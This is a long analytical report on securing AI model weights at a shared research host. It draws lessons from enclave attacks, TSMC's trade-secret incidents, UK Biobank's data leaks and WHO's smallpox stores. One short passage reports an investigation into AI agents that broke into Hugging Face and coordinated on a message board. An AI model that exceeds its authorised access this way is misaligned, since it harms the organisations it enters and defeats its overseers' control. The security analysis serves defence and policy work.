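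The software is another point of attack. If all the depositors approved the same operating system and evaluation tools, one flaw in that shared software would expose every depositor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the environment where engineers build the enclave's software as needing its own security. An attacker who broke into it could add malicious code before the developers approved the program, and the program's fingerprint would still match the approved one. Building from public source code makes this harder, since independent experts can look for malicious code and confirm that the program matches its source.

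Researchers have also defeated enclaves physically, for example by fitting a device between a processor and its memory. Chip makers have generally replied that enclaves are not meant to stop someone with physical access to the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* also describes protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited, and recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering.

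The worst result of a physical attack would be the theft of a chip's signing key. The thief could then imitate an enclave on an ordinary computer, sign a convincing attestation and receive the key to the weights. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest cannot be used to distinguish a chip's legitimate signature from one made with a stolen key. If developers accepted any genuine chip of the right type, the thief could buy one and take it apart in a laboratory instead of visiting the host.

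A host has some ways to limit the damage:

- Developers could accept attestations only from particular chips that inspectors had seen installed at the host. A key from a chip bought elsewhere would then be useless.
- The host could load one developer's model at a time. An intruder caught within a day would get at most one, though an undetected intruder could wait for the rest. In the earlier contest model, cutting the prize from 150 to 100 lowers the chance of a break-in from 0.55 to 0.45.
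- Different developers' models could run on different makers' chips, so that one flaw would expose only some of them.

Mixing chips may be hard in practice because not every AI chip has these protections. Google's TPU chips still lacked them when Jang reviewed the field in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Developers that normally use chips without these protections would have to adapt their models before depositing them.

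Guards and enclaves therefore cover each other's weaknesses. Guards keep strangers away from the chips, and encryption means that an employee with access to the building still needs specialised equipment and time alone with a machine to steal the weights. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly describes the technology as a significant extra layer of defence, though one with known weaknesses and no security certification. A host that bought enclaves but cut back on guards would be relying on the enclaves to stop physical attacks, which they are worst at resisting.

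### Visiting each developer instead

Researchers could also avoid making another copy of the weights by working at each developer's own site. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described on-site evaluation as preferred but unfeasible at the time. It has since become more realistic, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. But most evaluations up to 2026 did not include access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

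The investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face gives an idea of what a visit can achieve. MINT reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the AI agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. An enclave that held only the model would not have contained those records. But the scope OpenAI had agreed with the investigators beforehand excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

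Visits create no new store of weights, but they bring more people into the developer's buildings, and an evaluator who types questions into the developer's computers can't easily keep those questions secret. An enclave on the developer's own machines would keep them secret, much as the Gemini pilot did, without moving the weights. For a single evaluation of a single model, a shared host seems to add little to this.

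A host could still keep old models available after their developers lost interest, but that advantage is at risk if the developers hold the decryption keys. A developer that disliked a line of research could stop it by refusing to send the key, since the host could not decrypt the weights without it.

Contracts could require developers to release keys for approved research. A developer could also split its key into three parts, held by the developer, the host and an independent trustee, so that any two parts could unlock the model. The host and the trustee could then continue the research without the developer. But a thief who stole their two parts could also unlock the model without breaking into the developer's systems.

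## TSMC, which holds the chip designs of competing firms

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), founded in 1987, makes chips that other companies design. Its customers include direct rivals such as Nvidia and AMD, so it has to keep each customer's secrets from the others as well as from thieves. In 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers and took in NT$3,809 billion (about US$120 billion), according to its annual report.

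Each customer keeps its own copy of its chip design, so TSMC holds an additional copy, just as a research host would hold an additional copy of a developer's weights. TSMC's customers have a stronger reason than AI developers to accept the risk of theft, because a company without a chip factory has to give its design to a manufacturer. An AI developer can run its business without depositing its weights with a host.

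### What customers hand over

The main item a customer gives TSMC is a file that describes the shapes in every layer of the chip. The file may have gaps where the customer has licensed ready-made blocks of circuitry from another company, and TSMC fills in those gaps. TSMC then makes masks, which are patterned plates that control where light strikes the silicon, and uses them to print the circuits onto wafers.

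A chip design exists in several forms, and a thief could learn something from any of them, even a rejected wafer. TSMC's *Information Security* describes certified protection for every stage, from adding licensed circuit blocks to a design to storing, shipping and scrapping wafers. A research facility hosting model weights would likewise have to track backups and discarded disks as well as the original files.

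### Keeping rivals' designs apart

TSMC promises in its annual report that only authorised staff can see a particular customer's engineering and production data. Richard Thurston, TSMC's former top lawyer, gave more detail in an interview for *How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner* (Barrett, 2023). Employees, customers and suppliers all sign nondisclosure agreements. Firewalls separate the company's 16 manufacturing sites in Taiwan, so a hacker who gets into one can't easily reach the rest. Some factories use printer paper with metal strips that set off sensors at the exits if somebody tries to leave with a printout.

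*Information Security* does not specify whether an engineer who handles one customer's design may also work on a rival's. If so, a single corrupt engineer could do more damage.

Outsiders check some of these controls. By February 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified ten TSMC factories to make high-security chips. TSMC says that in 2023 it completed security questionnaires for 21 customers and that six customers carried out reviews. Those are small shares of its customers, whereas a host storing weights for five developers could let all five inspect its facility.

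Certification is not strong evidence of safety, however. TSMC has been certified since 2008 under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. It was certified during both of the failures described below, although the certificate may not have covered the systems involved.

### Why secrecy matters to TSMC's business

In 2011 Apple relied on Samsung to make the iPhone's most advanced processors, while also suing Samsung for copying the iPhone. Apple wanted a manufacturer it could trust. Thurston told Barrett that nobody doubted TSMC's manufacturing skill, and that its protection of trade secrets decided the matter. Apple first tested TSMC by splitting its orders between TSMC and Samsung in 2013, and later gave TSMC all of them. By 2023 Apple accounted for about 23% of TSMC's business.

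Thurston helped to design those protections and might overstate their importance. But TSMC still uses the same argument to win customers. According to *We don't compete with our customers* (Manners, 2023), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in May 2023 that TSMC was more trustworthy than Samsung and Intel because those companies develop their own products.

TSMC has a lot to lose if customers stop trusting it to protect their designs. Its largest customer paid it NT$727 billion in 2025, 19% of its revenue, and the second-largest paid another 17%. TSMC spent more than NT$1 billion that year on strengthening information security, about 0.03% of revenue. More than 1,000 employees took part in security work, along with over 1,800 outside security personnel.

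A smaller organisation could not buy the same protection with 0.03% of its revenue. At that rate, a host with a budget of US$50 million would have US$15,000 to spend, far less than one guard's annual salary. Even TSMC falls short of RAND's SL3 benchmark for security staff, which would be about 4,500 people for its workforce of 90,557.

TSMC's incentive to protect its customers' designs also has limits. Customers who want the most advanced chips have few alternatives, and moving a design to another manufacturer takes years. Customers also can't punish TSMC for a theft unless they find out about it. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to work better against failures that customers notice immediately, such as a halt in production, than against secret copying.

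### The August 2018 infection

On the evening of 3 August 2018, malware began to spread through TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It had arrived inside a new machine. Staff made a mistake while installing the machine, and the company's firewalls did not stop the malware from spreading, according to TSMC's 2018 annual report.

TSMC had about 80% of the affected machines working again by the afternoon of 5 August (TSMC, 2018) and the rest by the next day. The interruption delayed shipments and cost the company NT$2,596 million (US$85 million). According to Fortune's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus* (2018), TSMC was increasing production for Apple's next iPhones at the time, but did not name the customers whose orders were late.

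The infection disrupted production for many customers at once, but TSMC reported that it compromised no confidential information, which would include the customers' chip designs.

The infection does show that separate compartments can fail together. It reached more than one factory, so the firewalls between sites evidently had gaps. TSMC has since introduced an automated system that blocks the installation of unprotected machines, and has tightened network controls between machines and between factories.

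A research host that kept each developer's models on separate computers would face a similar danger whenever it connected a new computer. Malicious software that got in would still need a way to send the weights out, which an isolated network is meant to prevent. But the host might take longer than TSMC to notice the infection. TSMC noticed quickly because machines stopped working, while software written to steal weights would presumably be designed not to disrupt anything.

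### The theft of 2-nanometre secrets

The 2025 case concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its newest method of making chips. The secrets belonged to TSMC, not to its customers.

Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, part of a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. From August 2023 to mid-2025, Chen asked former colleagues for information that would help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon. The company wanted TSMC to approve those machines for mass production of 2-nanometre chips. The judge thought Chen's main motive was to do better at work, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*.

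*台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, describes two methods, neither of which required sophisticated hacking. Two engineers opened documents on their work laptops so that Chen Li-ming could photograph the screens with a phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, who was not authorized to use the relevant database, logged in with an unwitting colleague's username and password. From May 2024 to June 2025, Chen Wei-chieh photographed documents and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming.

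TSMC reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, and by the end of the month prosecutors had detained three suspects. On 27 August they indicted the three for offences that included stealing trade secrets and breaching the National Security Act, which protects technologies that Taiwan considers vital. Prosecutors later charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. In January 2026 they brought further charges after finding more of TSMC's secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage.

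A specialist court convicted all the defendants on 27 April 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports where the other defendants stood on that date.

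| Defendant | Role | Sentence | Status on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years in prison | Final after appeal |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years in prison | Final after appeal |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years in prison | Final, no appeal |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years in prison | Final, no appeal |
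| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee who deleted evidence | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million | Appeal pending |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Equipment supplier | NT$150 million fine, suspended if it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state | Final, no appeal |

Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company organised the theft. It also said in 2025 that it had no evidence that the secrets had reached anyone else.

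TrendForce, citing the newspaper Liberty Times, reported that TSMC complained to prosecutors after discovering nearly 1,000 photos of the 2-nanometre process. The photography had been going on for almost two years, so TSMC's monitoring detected it much too late to keep the information inside the company. TSMC nevertheless credited the monitoring with catching the problem early, according to The Standard's *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach initiates legal action*.

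Weights would be much harder to steal this way. If a photo of a screen captures 5,000 characters, or about 5 KB, a thief would need 200 million photos to copy a 1-terabyte model. But a single photo could capture a decryption key or a working method for getting past a model's safety filters. A host could ban phones from the rooms where staff view this information, but the ban would achieve little if they could open the same files on a laptop at home.

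The case also shows the risk from former employees, who know what is worth stealing and whom to ask for it. People qualified to run a research host would probably have friends at AI developers and evaluators, and many would later work there.

In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military.

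### Whether anyone has stolen customers' designs

There seems to be no publicly known theft of customers' designs from TSMC. That is mildly encouraging, since the company has held so many designs for so long, but there are several reasons not to give it much weight.

The theft of a chip design from TSMC could easily stay hidden, as could the theft of model weights. A rival could learn from a stolen design without producing anything that looked copied, and TSMC might discover the theft and settle privately with the customer.

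Public reports may not help much either. TSMC states in its annual report for 2025 that it suffered no financial losses or disruption from "material information security incidents" that year, the same year the 2-nanometre case came to light. The statement may be accurate, since stolen secrets don't necessarily cause an immediate loss and a company can judge an incident not to be material. But a reader who relied on it would not learn of the theft.

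Chip designs may also be less tempting to steal than model weights. Customers design their chips for a particular TSMC process, so a thief could not simply have another factory make the chip from a stolen file, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. A stolen design would still reveal a competitor's plans before launch, but once the chip is on sale, rivals can buy one and take it apart.

In December 2025 Focus Taiwan reported a warning that state-backed hackers, including the Chinese group APT41, were targeting TSMC for chip design and manufacturing secrets. TSMC warns investors that a major attack could expose customers' information, and does not guarantee that it can prevent one.

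The 2025 thieves took TSMC's own technology, which many of its engineers need for their work. Fewer engineers are supposed to have access to a customer's design, which may be why the known leak didn't involve one. If so, a host should worry most about the material that its staff share across all the models, such as evaluation tools and findings. However, restricting access does little if colleagues can use each other's accounts, as Chen Wei-chieh's borrowed password shows.

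### What a research host would have to lose

A research host could match TSMC's neutrality by not developing AI models of its own, but it would find it harder to match TSMC's financial motive to protect secrets. TSMC earns its money from making chips, and customers give it that work only if they trust it with their designs. A host might depend on grants from funders who would probably judge it by how much research it enabled. That would push it to admit more researchers and approve experiments faster, even when slower checks would be safer.

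Suppose, in the earlier contest model, that a theft of models worth 150 to the attacker would lose the host only 20 in grants and reputation. A host that considered only its own losses would spend less than 1 on defence, leaving a 0.93 chance of theft, whereas a host liable for the developers' full losses would spend 150.

Developers could create some of that motive by paying the host an annual fee that would end after a theft. The fee would have to be large, or the host would have to expect it for many years. Developers could also copy Apple's cautious start by depositing an old model first, and a newer one only after the host had passed inspections and simulated break-ins. A few years without a theft would be weak evidence that a newer model would be safe, though, because an old model might not attract the same thieves.

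TSMC also has an easier job in one respect than a research host, which would exist to let outsiders work on other organisations' models. TSMC's customers can check the progress of their own orders through its website, but they never need to enter its systems to study a rival's design.

Criminal law would probably also protect a host less well than it protects TSMC. The people convicted in the 2-nanometre case were within reach of Taiwan's courts, and Tokyo Electron had a strong reason to cooperate because TSMC was an important customer. A foreign intelligence agency that stole weights would have no such reason to cooperate, and its officers might never enter the host's country.

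## Secure research environments for health records

Unlike TSMC, an organisation that holds many medical records has to let outsiders in, because the records are only useful for research if many people can analyse them. In Britain, researchers increasingly analyse them in secure research environments, also called trusted research environments. These are guarded computer systems where approved researchers work on the records without taking copies away. Of existing arrangements, they are the closest in purpose to a shared host for model weights.

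### From an application to a checked result

Many British data services follow the "Five Safes", a framework from the Office for National Statistics that covers safe projects, people, data, settings and outputs. A typical study goes through five steps:

1. Researchers apply to use the data for a particular project, and a committee decides whether it is in the public interest.
2. The service checks and trains the researchers, and their institution signs a contract.
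3. The service replaces names, addresses and other direct identifiers with codes, which is called pseudonymisation.
4. The researchers log in and run their analysis inside the environment, which records what they do.
5. When they want to take out a table or graph, somebody outside the project first checks that it reveals nothing about any individual.

The last step, checking results before release, is necessary because a summary can identify a person. If a table shows that one man over 90 in a village was treated for alcoholism, the neighbours will know who he is. A checker might merge age groups, round the numbers or remove small counts. *Trust without safeguards*, an article from the publisher of the medical journal BMJ, argues that researchers are not experts in this kind of risk. Mature services therefore approve the analysis of data and the release of results separately.

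### The Goldacre Review's case for few platforms

*Better, Broader, Safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022) recommended that England's National Health Service (NHS) stop sending out copies of patient records and build a few secure research environments instead. The government commissioned the report, which is usually called the Goldacre Review.

At the time the NHS relied mainly on pseudonymisation and contracts to protect the copies it sent out. Goldacre and Morley considered both inadequate. Even in pseudonymised data, someone who knows a woman's approximate age, where she lives and roughly when she had her children can often find her record and read the rest of it. Contracts depend on trusting everyone who signs them, which gets harder as the number of users grows and makes officials slow to approve requests.

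Keeping copies at many sites also adds risk and cost, because each site needs its own security and nobody can oversee them all. If 1,500 institutions each hold a copy and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is 78%.

The review recommended having as few environments as possible, with no more than three national ones. It estimated that secure platforms would cost less than digitising a single hospital. It also recommended that the NHS map its existing bulk transfers of GP records and shut them down wherever possible once the new platforms could meet users' needs. The security argument depends on this last step, because if the old copies stay in circulation, a new platform adds another place where records can be stolen.

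### Objections about concentration and trust

The usual objection to a single store is that a thief could take more at once. The review acknowledged part of this, noting that pseudonymised records become easier to trace to individuals as a dataset covers more of the population, and that a larger group of users is more likely to include someone untrustworthy. But it wanted more than one national platform for other reasons. A sole operator could control who gets access, or fail to deliver a working service.

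Patients also have to trust the operator. In 2021 the NHS planned to collect GP records from across England and distribute them to various users, and an estimated 1.5 million people opted out. About three million had opted out of such sharing by the end of the year. The government revived the plan by promising that researchers would see the data only inside a secure environment.

Some critics think technical protection isn't enough. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, complains in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that institutions work around patients' choices and face no consequences. Inoue argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (2026) that secure environments and logs need to be tied to institutional accountability for what happens to the data afterwards.

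Even so, access to health records has become more centralised. In July 2026 Britain launched the Health Data Research Service as a single entry point to NHS data, according to BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026).

### Analysing records without seeing them

OpenSAFELY goes further than most secure environments by not letting researchers see individual records. Goldacre, the review's main author, led the University of Oxford team that created it in 2020 to study COVID-19, before the review recommended this kind of platform. OpenSAFELY can run analyses across the GP records of about 58 million people.

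Researchers using OpenSAFELY write their code with dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes invented patients. When the code works, they submit it, and OpenSAFELY runs it automatically on the real records. Trained staff check the resulting tables and graphs before releasing them. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code and a log of every job, so anyone can see what a researcher did with the data.

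OpenSAFELY has national reach, but it runs inside the data centres of the two companies whose software most English GPs use. It left the records there instead of gathering them in a new building. The equivalent for model weights would be closer to structured access at the developers' own sites than to a shared host.

### UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, took much longer to stop sending out copies. It opened to researchers in 2012 and let approved projects download pseudonymised data, on condition that they kept it secure and deleted it when they finished. More than 4,000 projects received data this way, according to a review by its oversight committee that UK Biobank (2026) published in June.

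In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to all its researchers because whole-genome data was too large to send out. Researchers could still download most other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default and blocked downloads of the files it supplied there. They could still download their own results, and nobody checked these results first.

| | Downloads | UK Biobank's platform, mid-2024 to April 2026 | OpenSAFELY |
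|---|---|---|---|
| Where researchers analyse the records | Their own institutions | One cloud platform | The GP software companies' data centres |
| Can researchers see individual records? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does anyone check results before they leave? | No | No | Yes |

The platform also didn't remove the old copies. In April 2026 about 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloaded data. About 700 institutions whose contracts had ended hadn't confirmed deleting their copies. Another 200 or so had exemptions from the download ban. The exemption process began after medical imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

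### Data posted by accident

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some UK Biobank users uploaded participants' data along with it. On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that this had happened dozens of times. One dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. A reporter found a consenting volunteer's hospital records using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

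UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices over such uploads to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ editorial by Rocher and Morley (2026). The editorial accused the charity of playing down the exposure.

Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will in 14 years. This is weak reassurance, since somebody who identified a participant for a bad purpose would have little reason to report it. UK Biobank also announced in a statement that it had suspended a major US university over one researcher's carelessness. From 30 April, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* required researchers to scan their code for data before posting it.

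### Data offered for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered analysis services or published statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' data, and one of those advertised records on all 500,000 people. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

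The committee's report traced two of the three listings to a postgraduate researcher and a temporary employee, who had each used a registered colleague's account, much as one of the thieves at TSMC had done. The screenshot in the third listing matched data supplied to one hospital's project, but a dataset obtained from the seller matched data supplied to a different project. UK Biobank had not explained the discrepancy.

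UK Biobank believes all three sellers took the data from the platform. The download block covered only the original files, so a user could alter a file, label it as results and export it.

People inside and outside UK Biobank knew about this weakness. In 2025 UK Biobank had agreed with the government to keep GP records off the platform until it had output checks, but it left the other data there without them. In March 2026 medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had noted that the platform seemed to lack such checks.

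UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, interrupting the work of researchers around the world. It first expected to reopen in early May, but *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) describes a plan for a gradual reopening from September, at first with no downloads, even of results. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had approved the platform, but the government and the bodies that supply health data still had to agree (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice dated 26 November, describes a staged reopening.

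### Whether the losses came from the store or the copies

The committee blames the GitHub uploads of UK Biobank data mainly on copies that researchers had downloaded, while the data for sale apparently came from the central platform. Neither leak required an outsider to break into the store.

The evidence about the sales is less certain. UK Biobank relied heavily on what the hospitals told it, and at least one of the projects had also downloaded data in earlier years. UK Biobank was still going through the platform's logs when the committee reported.

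The number of known incidents may also exaggerate how much riskier the copies were, because anyone can find data posted on GitHub, whereas a spy who copied records from the platform would not advertise them. UK Biobank's monitoring missed even the public sale listings.

Even so, scattering the copies did not make each loss smaller, which is the main benefit people expect from spreading things out. Many researchers had downloaded data on most of the participants, so a single careless upload could expose more than 400,000 people, close to the 500,000 advertised by one of the sellers who had used the platform.

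UK Biobank's platform failed because it let people take out individual records, so any account could be the source of another copy. A borrowed login would have been much less useful at OpenSAFELY, which does not show users any patient's record and has staff check files before release. UK Biobank's experience is therefore a stronger argument for checking exports than against central stores.

### What carries over to model weights

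The basic method of bringing code to the data and checking what leaves carries over well to model weights. Under the SL5 Task Force's rules, researchers might develop their tools on a less sensitive model, which would serve the same purpose as OpenSAFELY's dummy data. This approach suits planned experiments better than exploratory work.

The Goldacre Review's case for having few platforms applies less well to model weights. A central platform for health records could replace copies already scattered across many research sites, but researchers hold few copies of closed weights for a central facility to replace. OpenSAFELY is also evidence that outsiders can do research on a very large scale while the data stays with its existing holders.

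UK Biobank's exemptions point to a problem that a host of model weights could also face. If the host's tools didn't support some kinds of white-box research, those researchers would ask for copies of the weights, and each exception would weaken the argument for a central store.

A host could also borrow UK Biobank's method of tracing leaks. UK Biobank could match even a screenshot to a project because it recorded which identifiers it had supplied to whom. A developer could make tiny, harmless changes to the weights it deposited, so that it could tell whether a stolen copy came from the host. A thief might disguise these changes, and tracing the copy wouldn't recover it, but it would help settle who was liable.

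Losing one depositor's trust would matter more to a host of model weights than to UK Biobank, because the host would have far fewer depositors. Of the about 425,000 UK Biobank participants whom the charity could contact, only 158 had confirmed by 22 May 2026 that they were withdrawing because of the sale listings. A host with five developers would lose a fifth of its depositors if one withdrew.

### Small tables and large research outputs

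Export checks work for health data because the most useful results are small. A table showing how well a drug works may have a few dozen numbers, and a trained person can read all of them. Even so, UK Biobank estimated that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it ordered an automated system. It emailed 28,582 researchers when the platform closed, which would have meant about 350 researchers per checker. A facility holding model weights for use by 50 researchers would have far fewer requests, but some would be much harder to check.

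Interpretability researchers, for example, sometimes train a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that translates activations into a longer list of features that people can more easily understand. If a layer has 10,000 activations and the researcher wants a million features, the autoencoder contains about 20 billion numbers and takes up 40 GB. RAND's SL4 limit would allow 50 GB a year out for a 1-terabyte model, so exporting the autoencoder for a single layer would use most of that allowance.

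A checker could not find stolen weights by reading those 20 billion numbers. A table with a row for each patient is easy to spot, but weights hidden in a file of legitimate research results would look like the rest of the file. Even without stolen weights, the file could be valuable. The committee's report warns that a model trained on participants' data might reproduce that data, so UK Biobank can't treat trained models as harmless results. Similarly, a researcher could train a small model inside a host on a closed model's answers and leave with a distilled imitation.

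Unlike a small leak of health records, a small leak of model weights usually does little damage. Suppose each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants has 50 diagnosis codes, and each code takes up four bytes. The codes would total 100 MB, a tenth of the 1 GB a month that RAND suggests as an example limit for one researcher. Under the same limit, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 80 years, although compression or several accomplices would shorten that. A limit on volume can therefore give weights much of the protection that health records can get only from careful inspection.

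UK Biobank requires projects to return their results so that others can build on them. A host could likewise keep large results, such as an autoencoder, on its own machines for other researchers to use, and release only the graphs and measurements needed for a paper.

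## The two remaining stores of smallpox virus

UK Biobank built a central platform but left hundreds of downloaded copies of its data at research institutions. The World Health Organization (WHO) consolidated stocks of smallpox virus much more completely. As the disease disappeared in the late 1970s, WHO persuaded almost every laboratory that held the virus to destroy it or hand it over. Since 1984 there have been only two declared stores. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994 and is now at Vector, a research centre in Koltsovo, Siberia.

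### From 75 laboratories to two

In 1975 WHO asked governments and 823 virus laboratories about remaining stocks of smallpox virus. It learned of 75 holders, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's 1988 history of the eradication campaign. Laboratories typically kept a sample to compare with material from patients who might have smallpox.

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, urged laboratories in 1976 to destroy any smallpox virus they didn't need. In 1978 it asked every laboratory outside WHO's network of collaborating centres to destroy its virus or send it to one of those centres, as Third World Network recounts. A WHO commission then recommended allowing at most four stores.

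| Date | Laboratories known to hold the virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| End of 1977 | 18 |
| End of 1978 | 13 |
| End of 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1980 | 6 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| End of 1982 | 3 |
| End of 1983 | 2 |

Most laboratories had little use for the virus once the disease was gone, and keeping it had become frightening. In 1978, ten months after the last natural case, an outbreak linked to a laboratory began in Birmingham, England. Five of the eight European laboratories that still held the virus gave it up by the end of 1979.

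South Africa was the last country to give up its virus. It was politically isolated and feared it could not diagnose a suspected case without its own samples. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the WHO history, describes how the virologist Keith Dumbell resolved this by supplying copied fragments of the virus's DNA, which cannot cause an infection. In December 1983 the South African health minister destroyed the country's 177 vials in a steam steriliser while Dumbell watched.

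The US Army and laboratories in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain sent samples to the CDC. By the late 1990s the CDC had about 450 samples and Vector had 120, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). Both institutions had filed inventories with WHO.

Few laboratories seem to have had a witness like Dumbell, and WHO relied largely on what governments and laboratory directors told it. Several laboratories declared in good faith that they had no virus, but later found some and either destroyed it privately or took it to a WHO centre. The true number of holders in 1975 was therefore somewhat higher than 75.

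### How WHO inspects the two stores

A 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both stores every two years. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts usually visit after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for annual maintenance, so they can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. WHO publishes the experts' reports after removing sensitive details.

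Inspectors last visited the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) reported that the CDC still met international standards and had no problems that needed immediate correction, but asked it for a plan to make further improvements. WHO reached much the same conclusion in 2017. Inspectors last visited Vector in November 2025.

Inspections have not kept to the two-year schedule, though. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023. In September 2019, an explosion at Vector started a fire and injured one person. Firstpost (2019) reported that workers had been repairing a sanitary inspection room, which the Russian authorities said contained no biological material. There is no sign that the explosion exposed any virus, but WHO's next listed inspection came four years later. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay, since inspectors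 didn't visit the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022 either.

Inspections also depend on governments letting the inspectors in. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). A letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned that leaving increased the risk to Americans, because WHO sets the rules for both stores and governs their inspection. The CDC still admitted WHO's inspectors three months later. Developers that deposited weights with a host could protect themselves better by making inspection a condition of the contract.

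### Virus outside the two stores

On 1 July 2014 a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The scientist opened a cardboard box and found a vial labelled "Variola", the scientific name for smallpox virus. In all, there were 12 boxes with 327 vials of various materials, made between about 1946 and 1964. Six of the vials contained smallpox virus, and tests indicated that it was still viable, according to WHO.

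The FDA's review of the incident (FDA, 2016) found that several laboratories shared the room and nobody was responsible for everything in it. The agency had not made a full inventory in 1980, when WHO declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when a US programme to control dangerous biological materials took effect. Staff also mishandled the discovery. They took about five hours to contact the official responsible for such materials, and one of them then carried all the boxes to another building by hand.

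The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials observed. A search of all US government laboratories found no more smallpox virus.

Forgotten stocks had turned up earlier, in California and Tanzania in 1979 and at the bottom of a freezer in Eastern Europe in the 1990s. David Heymann, a former WHO official, told Medical Xpress (2014) that it was hard to say whether any others remained.

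A government might also have hidden some of the virus deliberately. The National Academies cited testimony to the US Congress that scientists in the former Soviet Union had continued large-scale experiments with biological weapons after a 1972 treaty banned them. Vector itself did weapons research in the Soviet era. In 1995 advisers to the US government referred to evidence of a threat from unregistered stocks of smallpox virus. None of this proves that a hidden stock exists today, but inspecting the two declared stores could not rule one out.

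### Whether to destroy the last stocks

WHO's expert committee first recommended destroying the remaining virus in 1986. In 1994 its members unanimously supported destruction, and most wanted it to happen in June 1996. The World Health Assembly postponed the date to June 1999, subject to another vote. By January 1999 only five of the committee's nine members wanted immediate destruction, while two wanted to destroy the virus after a review in five years and two wanted to keep it indefinitely.

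Those who favour destruction argue that any store could have an accident or a theft, and that people no longer have immunity from vaccination. Countries that had smallpox most recently have been especially worried. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, reports two more arguments for destruction: scientists already have the virus's full genome, and manufacturers can make vaccines without the virus. A WHO-commissioned review concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

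The main argument for keeping the virus is that somebody else may have it. If so, researchers need to know whether drugs and vaccines work against smallpox itself, which tests with related viruses in animals can't fully show. Grant, in *Researchers*, describes how three scientists, led by the CDC's Inger Damon, appealed for a delay in destroying the virus, arguing that there was still research to do.

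Supporters of keeping the virus have won so far. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping it for work on smallpox and mpox, a related disease, and plans another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

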